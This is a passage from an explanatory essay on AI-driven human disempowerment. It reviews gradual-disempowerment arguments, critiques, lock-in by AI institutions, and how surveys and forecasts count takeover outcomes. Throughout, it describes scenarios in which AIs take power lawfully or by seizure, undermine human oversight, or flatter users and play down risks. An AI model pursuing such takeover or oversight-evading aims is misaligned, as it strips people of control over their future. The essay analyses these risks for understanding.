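Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AIs write the stories, recommend them and eventually make up much of the audience, ideas can spread without doing people any good.

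Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with encouraging public education and wider political rights, even under authoritarian governments such as those that once ruled South Korea and Taiwan. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that is funded by taxes on AI companies and polices its streets with machines doesn't have these constraints. The closest existing example is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and tends to be less accountable to its citizens.

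Oil states are better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose comfort. Kuwait and Qatar don't rely on income tax, yet their citizens are well off. But their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, and have to worry about revolt. Pensioners in rich countries also live well without working, but they vote, and they have working children, which nobody would have in an economy run by AIs.

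### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another for the worse as easily as they can correct one that stops serving people. Governments can correct companies by regulating them, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both law and public opinion. Companies that had replaced their workers with AIs could use the profits to lobby against limits on replacing more.

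Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody is poor, but people who used to fund the government now depend on it for money, so power shifts from them to the government. If it also protects them from manipulative AI media, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would make the government more responsive, but also more vulnerable to whoever shapes voters' opinions.

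Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks. This is close to peaceful AI dominance as the earlier cases describe it, and Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never falls. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use, so food could become unaffordable even while entertainment stayed cheap.

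Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be permanent because people would lose the usual ways of reversing it. Strikes achieve nothing if employers don't need the strikers, protests achieve little if the police can predict and prevent them, and people can't easily challenge laws that only AIs understand. They think this could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources and institutions would no longer have to provide it.

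This last step is weaker than the others, because institutions that don't need people may still look after them, just as people keep pets that do no work. If the rest of the argument is right, institutions would lose one powerful reason to keep people comfortable. Human comfort would then depend on whether whoever held power cared about people for their own sake.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods usually organise, and he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. He borrows a historian's comparison of technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

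Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that society would slide smoothly into disempowerment. But people could fight over AI and lose. Their chances of winning would be best while employers and armies still needed them, though what they had lost by then might still seem too little to fight over.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the scale of the problem by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. In January 2025, they described labour's share as remarkably stable. But people could lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If those teams outsold all-human teams while reflecting human values less well, employment figures would not show the change.

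### What if every AI serves its user?

The main reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people with loyal AIs would see the danger coming and stop it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that if each AI really serves the person it works for, the problem won't be existential. People would ask their AIs where a new way of running a company or government was likely to lead, and would choose something else if the answer was that humans would lose all power. They wouldn't need to be public-spirited, because shareholders and politicians rarely want to lose their own power.

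Humans could also keep their share of wealth. If they start out owning nearly everything and their AIs invest as skilfully as anyone else's, that share needn't shrink unless they spend more than others do. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a detailed critique of the paper, adds that if competition didn't keep AIs' wages near subsistence, people could tax those wages at more than 50%.

On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with everything. The critique accepts that most citizens could lose their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, but doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose theirs, because they could get truthful advice and are few enough to strike a deal. Its guess is that a future in which all humans lose power even though AIs are aligned is about ten times less likely than either an extreme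 concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AIs.

One of the paper's authors answered that even perfectly loyal AIs might not solve problems that require people to act together. If several neighbouring governments were in an arms race and each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author wasn't certain which would happen, and thought the dispute depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

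The same author compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the humans represent the monkeys faithfully, but others want the land. The representatives can't pursue money as freely as their competitors, so they gradually lose influence. Even monkeys with savings eventually have to sell their part of the forest, and then rent uses up what they have left.

A defender of the paper described two rival teams of humans and AIs. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and the other adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. If that condition weakens the second team and only the stronger team survives, the surviving team is the one whose humans gave up control. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive, and thought that making AIs safe might involve a one-time sacrifice rather than a permanent handicap.

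Slower growth shrinks the careful team's share of wealth far more in the long run than a one-time loss does. Suppose the teams start with equal wealth. If the careful team gives up 20% of its wealth once and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps 44% of the total forever. If caution instead lowers its growth from 10% a year to 9% while the other team still grows at 10%, its share falls from half to a tenth in about 240 years.

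People also have to want good advice. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists, who would have warned him against price controls in Venezuela. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes how something similar might happen with AI. Companies compete to sell AIs that flatter people and play down long-term risks, and fewer and fewer customers buy the truthful AIs that are still for sale. People who let their AIs pursue pointless projects come to believe that they have no right to judge what an AI wants.

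If AIs are loyal, which is a large assumption, Greenblatt's reply is persuasive against the claim that every human would lose power. It gives less reason to think that humans without power would stay comfortable. A person with no savings, job or political influence would depend on a few rich humans instead of on AIs, and might be no safer.

### When AIs buy the farmland

People could lose their food supply without anyone breaking a law if, for example, AIs bought up farmland and used it for something else. Barnett answers that abundance will make it easy to provide for everyone. Whether it does depends on prices, because growth makes some things cheaper but not necessarily those in fixed supply.

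In the earlier example, human wealth grew by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%, so after 198 years humans were about 15,000 times richer. If the price of land kept pace with AI wealth, it would rise nearly 160 million-fold, and humans could afford only about a ten-thousandth as much land as when they started. People who already owned farms could keep them unless they had to pay taxes based on market value.

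Barnett can reply that food doesn't have to come from farmland. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If factories could turn a tenth of their electricity into food energy, feeding one person would take about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $1,300 a year, which someone with an income of $50,000 could easily afford.

But AIs would want energy too. If the price of energy rose by 10% a year and incomes by 5%, this person's food would take up their whole income in less than 80 years. Prices couldn't rise like that for long if AIs learned to collect energy in space, since the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. So the dangerous period would be when AIs were already rich but still mostly confined to this planet.

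A government could protect people during that period by reserving farmland or taxing AIs to pay for food. Neither would be difficult in an economy as rich as Barnett expects. But a government has to want to do it, so his answer is convincing only if people keep some political influence or their rulers care about them.

### A small sacrifice for an AI

Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy, so AIs that could collect most of that energy would give up very little by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give it, but that doesn't mean he will.

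Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. He compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77, which would work only if nobody else sold him one for less. As in the example of the human and the Mind, trade protects the weaker partner only if nobody would gain more by taking the resources it lives on. When cars arrived, owners sent many horses to the slaughterhouse because the horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Human work might similarly be worth less to an AI than the sunlight that keeps the workers alive.

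This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AIs will leave the Earth alone simply because space is big. But Yudkowsky limits the conclusion to AIs that don't care about people. He points out that an AI that did care could keep every human body running on 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Those 800 gigawatts are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent.

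Nesov claims in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that slight concern for humans would be enough. This is compatible with what Yudkowsky says about sunlight, but the two disagree about whether AIs are likely to have even slight concern.

One reader of Nesov's post thought the comparison with billionaires counted against his argument, because wanting something a little is different from wanting it enough to act. Nesov replied that billionaires can't help everyone with a similar claim on them, whereas there is only one humanity to save. Another reader pointed out that people spend money on endangered species and historic objects, and that AIs could preserve humanity with a similar fraction of their resources. But an AI might think that storing a scan of everyone's brain was enough.

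Competition between AIs wouldn't necessarily eliminate the generous ones. Suppose AIs reinvest their income and grow by 10% a year, and some give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that growth to let sunlight keep reaching the Earth. Selfish AIs would take about 17 billion years to become twice as rich as the generous ones. But if the generous AIs spent on human needs a tenth of the income they could otherwise reinvest, as they might while AIs were confined to the Earth, the selfish ones would be twice as rich in only 76 years.

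Another reader argued that an impatient AI might want the Earth's surface immediately for its first factories, even if it had a slight wish for humanity to survive in the long run. Nesov agreed that AIs would have to decide to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve. His case for slight concern is therefore stronger for AIs that already have the resources of space than for AIs that don't have them yet.

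Nesov's view also depends on that concern lasting. He thinks it could last indefinitely if AIs were competent and coordinated enough to keep their own values, and those of their descendants, from drifting.

### How AIs could make an arrangement permanent

Human institutions rarely last for more than a few centuries. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Forethought examines four reasons why governments have fallen or changed course:

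- Foreign powers invade them or set an example that undermines them.
- Leaders grow old and die, and their successors want something different.
- New technology favours new values, as farming favoured hierarchy.
- Soldiers and citizens rebel.

AIs could remove four threats to a government's rule. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and AIs don't age. Technology stops changing once a civilisation has invented everything important. AI soldiers loyal to the government wouldn't join a coup and could outnumber anyone who did.

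An institution would also need to preserve knowledge of its original purpose. It could store whole AI minds that understood its founders' intentions and consult them in hard cases, since a written constitution can't answer every question that comes up later. It could keep many copies in different places and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If each of three copies independently had a 1% chance of being wrong about something, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With nine copies, the chance would be about one in 80 million.

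AIs' values might still drift as they learn. Forethought suggests restarting an AI from its original state for important decisions, so that its later experiences can't have altered its values. A sufficiently cautious institution could even ban philosophical arguments that might shift its AIs' values. Forethought is less certain about this part of the argument than about the part on storing information, because nobody can list every possible source of drift.

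If the institution stayed loyal to its purpose, the main remaining threats would be aliens, unexpected physical events and eventually running out of usable energy. Forethought is especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could halt progress altogether if it had to. Leaving aliens aside, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what AIs could do and don't predict what anyone will choose to do.

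An institution could become this stable gradually. Rulers might first secure their government for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for centuries. The government might become permanent without anyone ever deciding to make it so.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even while people still held elections, if voters' decisions made no difference.

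### Would people want their comfort to be permanent?

Even a small yearly risk adds up over a long life. In Bostrom's model, people have a life expectancy of about 1,400 years after a successful launch of superintelligence. Adding a 0.1% chance each year that AIs stop supporting humans and everyone dies would reduce that to about 590 years. So even someone who cares only about people now alive has a strong reason to want a lasting guarantee of that support.

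But a guarantee that made human comfort permanent by fixing the whole arrangement in place would also prevent humans from ever regaining control. Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on what would probably happen without it. Suppose, as before, that a human-run future is worth 1, permanent comfort under AIs 0.1 and extinction 0. Assume also that without a guarantee, people eventually either die out, or regain control while most of the cosmic endowment is still unused. The table ignores the value of the years before either happens.

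| Yearly chance of extinction | Yearly chance of regaining control | Chance of regaining control first | Expected value without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 9% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 1% | 0.01 |

With these values, people should refuse the guarantee if their chance of regaining control in any year is more than a ninth of their chance of dying out. In the top row, accepting it would lower expected value from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 80%. By Greaves's test with a 50% threshold, accepting it would be an existential catastrophe, even though it would save everyone's life. In the bottom row, accepting it would raise expected value tenfold.

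People might not have to choose between these extremes. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AIs could guarantee human welfare forever but leave the division of power and resources open to renegotiation. People would have the best chance of getting such terms while AIs still needed something from humans.

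## How surveys and forecasts count the outcome

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In the best-known survey question about AI risk, it asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected AIs to take charge and keep everyone alive and comfortable forever would have trouble answering. Their answer could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on whether they counted that loss of control as severe.

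### What AI Impacts asked in 2023

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of those they contacted took part. Each participant got one of three versions of the question at random. In the first, participants estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause the outcome at any time. The second named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first.

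| Cause and time limit | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Answers were three points higher on average when the question named losing control of AI as the cause, a gap that would rarely arise by chance in groups this large. They should not have been higher, because losing control is only one way in which AI advances could cause the outcome. Naming that cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects and cite a much larger one from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked.

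Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the question was framed. Many also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation didn't mention risk, that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, and that those who had hardly thought about the subject before also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the 5% doesn't come from a few enthusiasts, but it doesn't show what respondents thought they were estimating.

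### Should someone who expects comfort answer yes?

Suppose a respondent expects Barnett's future, in which humans live like well-off retirees in an economy that AIs own. Humans would lose power permanently. The loss would also be severe if severity means how much power they lose, since they would have almost as little influence over civilisation as if they had died out. But if severity means how bad the loss is, Nesov would call it severe and Barnett would not.

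The first reading fits the grammar better, because "severe" describes the disempowerment. However, "similarly" compares the disempowerment with extinction, and most people would compare the two by how bad they are. AI Impacts sometimes shortens the phrase to "extinction or similar", which also suggests the second reading. It tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which can catch confusing words but can't ensure that thousands of researchers agree on what makes a future bad.

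The words "the human species" also matter. Ord and Bostrom would count some AIs as part of humanity, and Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants. A respondent who shared Hanson's view might look forward to a flourishing civilisation of AIs and still have to report a high probability, because the question is about the fate of *Homo sapiens*.

The same person could reasonably give very different answers to the three versions. If people willingly hand decisions to AIs they could have controlled, AI advances caused the loss of power, but human inability to control AI arguably did not. With the 100-year limit, the respondent also has to decide whether disempowerment happens at the point of no return, as in Ord's dating of a delayed catastrophe, or only when AIs use the galaxies.

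### Did some researchers approve of disempowerment?

A second question in the 2023 survey offers a rough check. Participants assumed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, and the example of an extremely bad effect was human extinction. Someone who expected comfortable disempowerment and approved of it could assign a high probability to "extinction or severe disempowerment" and a low one to "extremely bad".

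On average, participants put the chance of extremely bad effects at 9%, and the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 16.2% in the version without a named cause or time limit. A reader of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a forum post about the results, suggested apparently inconsistent answers would make sense if some people think severe disempowerment is good. The reader then realised the discussion was about a different pair of questions, but the explanation fits this pair well. At face value, about seven of the 16 percentage points would be disempowerment that respondents didn't consider extremely bad.

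This comparison is weak evidence. In 2022 the corresponding averages were 14% and 15.7%, so relying on it would imply that researchers came to see disempowerment much more favorably in about a year. The medians in 2023 were both 5%. Respondents who have to divide 100% among several outcomes may also put some probability on each, which leaves less for the worst one. Grace and colleagues think the answers are similar enough to suggest that respondents mostly took "extremely bad" to mean extinction or severe disempowerment.

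Almost everybody answered both kinds of question, so we would learn more by comparing each person's two answers than by comparing averages. Asking about extinction and comfortable disempowerment separately would be better still.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed answers from 1,580 people. For the general version of the question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, twice the 2023 median.

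Of the 1,489 people who answered across all three versions, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The doubling of the median overstates how much the answers changed. Many people seem to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more of them choose 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents had already answered at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The mean for the general question rose by only two percentage points.

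These figures don't show whether researchers had become more afraid of extinction or had started to think AIs might push humans aside. The answers also predate the AI incidents and public warnings of 2026. Portfolio adds that the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues where AI Impacts finds participants.

Other studies have reused the question, so their results share its ambiguity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% from an audience at Harvard before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the question from 241 language models, but warns that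 the models probably echo published polls of experts.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used wording that fits peaceful AI dominance more closely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing either extinction before 2050 or a comparable, permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Humans with one galaxy in four billion would clearly have lost control of most of the future, though people could disagree about whether that loss is "comparable" to extinction. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%. Some respondents thought it was low, and others thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

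### Forecasts that count only deaths

Many of the starkest warnings leave out comfortable disempowerment. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neither figure measures how likely humans are to keep control if they survive. Irving's other 50% could be mostly human rule or mostly comfortable AI rule.

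Other forecasters define catastrophe by a threshold of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. Examples of a catastrophic outcome included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if people carried on as usual.

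By the second standard, a cyberattack that cost $101 billion would be catastrophic even if everyone had recovered within a decade, but the peaceful and permanent loss of four billion galaxies would not be if nobody died and people got richer in the process. Thresholds like these are still practical for forecasting, because people can check afterwards whether a million people died and forecasters can learn from their mistakes, while no one could determine whether humanity had lost most of its potential.

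### Forecasts that separate losing power from catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the step from disempowerment to catastrophe explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the danger by 2070 into six claims, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People will be able to build AIs that plan and act strategically, at a price they can afford (65%).
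- They will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that people still want to use (40%).
- Some of these AIs will seek power in ways that nobody intended and do enormous damage (65%).
- This will grow until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%, though Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The last claim matters most here because his probability for it leaves a 5% chance that humans could lose power forever without an existential catastrophe. If he had given that claim 50%, the product would have fallen from 5.1% to 2.7%.

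His 95% doesn't apply easily to peaceful AI dominance. AIs that take power against their designers' intentions have shown that their aims differ from what people wanted, which is a reason to expect them to use the galaxies badly. That evidence is missing when AIs keep contracts and pay for what they acquire. So someone could accept his 95% for a seizure of power and choose a much lower number for a gradual purchase, while still thinking that only the result matters.

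Paul Christiano also separated deaths from other losses in "My views on 'doom'" (2023). He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of this, 11 percentage points came from an AI takeover and nine from other causes, such as more destructive wars. His chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future irreversibly in the same period was 46%:

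- An AI takeover, whether or not most people die: 22%.
- Most people dying without a takeover: 9%.
- Some other irreversible mistake, such as a permanent dystopia or an unwise commitment: 15%.

Christiano expected most people to survive in half of the futures with an AI takeover, but he counted every future with a takeover as ruined. If he had counted only mass deaths, his figure would have been less than half as large. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning is mainly about timing, so we can't use it to update his 2023 percentages.

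### Galaxies or a few server racks

Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40%. His estimate includes illegitimate takeovers that many humans survive, but not honest trade that leaves AIs with everything.

Nesov asked Greenblatt how much of the other 60% leaves humans with galaxies, and how much leaves them with "a few server racks". Greenblatt replied that he doesn't expect humans to lose power to AIs without a misaligned takeover, except perhaps to successors they choose. He thinks such a loss is possible but too unlikely to change how he talks about the risk.

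Nesov disagrees about what is in the remainder. He gives extinction a 15–30% chance and thinks perhaps 90% of the other futures involve permanent disempowerment. That makes disempowerment without extinction 63–77% likely and leaves 7–9% for futures in which humans do better. Elsewhere he gave a lower figure, 2%, for humanity getting a significant part of the endowment. Both estimates are rough.

These two forecasters could agree about how likely people are to die and still give estimates 50 percentage points apart. Two people who both say "40%" might also be worried about different futures, one about mass killing and the other about humans living comfortably under AI dominance.

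To see how much the counting matters, suppose that someone has the following beliefs:

- AIs kill everyone: 15%.
- AIs seize power and keep humans poor or oppressed forever: 5%.
- AIs seize power but keep humans comfortable: 15%.
- AIs gain power lawfully and keep humans comfortable: 45%.
- Humans keep control: 20%.

| What the person counts as "doom" | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| Extinction only | 15% |
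| Extinction or lasting misery | 20% |
| Any illegitimate AI takeover | 35% |
| Any permanent loss of human control | 80% |

This person could truthfully answer the AI Impacts question with either 20% or 80% without changing any prediction about how capable AIs will be, how hard they are to align or what they will do to anyone. The 60-point difference is four times the person's estimate of extinction.

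A single probability of doom also doesn't show how much comfort is worth. If a future in which humans keep control is worth 1, and extinction and lasting misery are worth 0, these beliefs give the future an expected value of 0.74 when the comfortable futures are worth 0.9, and 0.2 when they are worth nothing. If a forecaster gave the five probabilities separately, readers with different values could do this calculation themselves.

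### What the public counts as a loss

Opinion polls also mix the outcomes together, though some separate them. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll of 1,770 American adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. Fifty-three per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. At least one respondent in ten must therefore have considered loss of control likely but not destruction. But people who expect AI to become uncontrollable might be imagining anything from constant accidents to the benevolent AI rule of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

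In September 2026, Politico asked 2,064 American adults about AI destroying humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Someone who expected a comfortable life under AIs would have no obvious way to say so when answering this question, or to say whether they would mind.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment, replacing his war that kills 99% of people with a catastrophe that kills 80%. Their 2,507 participants were members of the public in Britain and the United States, and British students. Participants counted as finding extinction uniquely bad if they agreed with Parfit that going from the catastrophe to extinction made a bigger difference than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead.

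In the basic version, only about 23% of participants found extinction uniquely bad. The share was about 44% when the victims were zebras instead of humans, and about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It rose to about three-quarters when participants were told that survivors would build a utopia.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber conclude that people usually focus on the deaths rather than the lost future. The sterilisation version is the closest to peaceful AI dominance, because nobody dies and the main loss is what would have come later, but the match is loose because humans under comfortable AI rule go on having children. Still, the results suggest that people who hear only that everyone will be safe and well may judge this future much more favourably than people who also hear what humanity might have achieved. Neither reaction is obviously better informed,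 because a description of a lost utopia leaves out how likely humans were to build it.

### Control in public documents

Official and public statements often describe loss of control without mentioning how well people would live. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, a January 2025 expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An AI that nobody could remove would meet this definition whether it was benevolent or murderous.

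The same edition distinguishes active loss of control, in which AIs work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. People might stop because AIs make decisions too quickly or in ways too complicated to follow, or because they trust the AIs. Passive loss of control is very similar to the gradual delegation that leads to peaceful AI dominance, but it need not be permanent disempowerment, since people who have stopped checking on AIs may be able to start again.

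The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, lists human economic obsolescence and disempowerment, the loss of freedom and control, and possible extinction as separate concerns. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Barnett's retirees would already be economically obsolete. Even if they were perfectly safe, the requirement of safe and controllable development would not have been met if they could no longer control the AIs that supported them.
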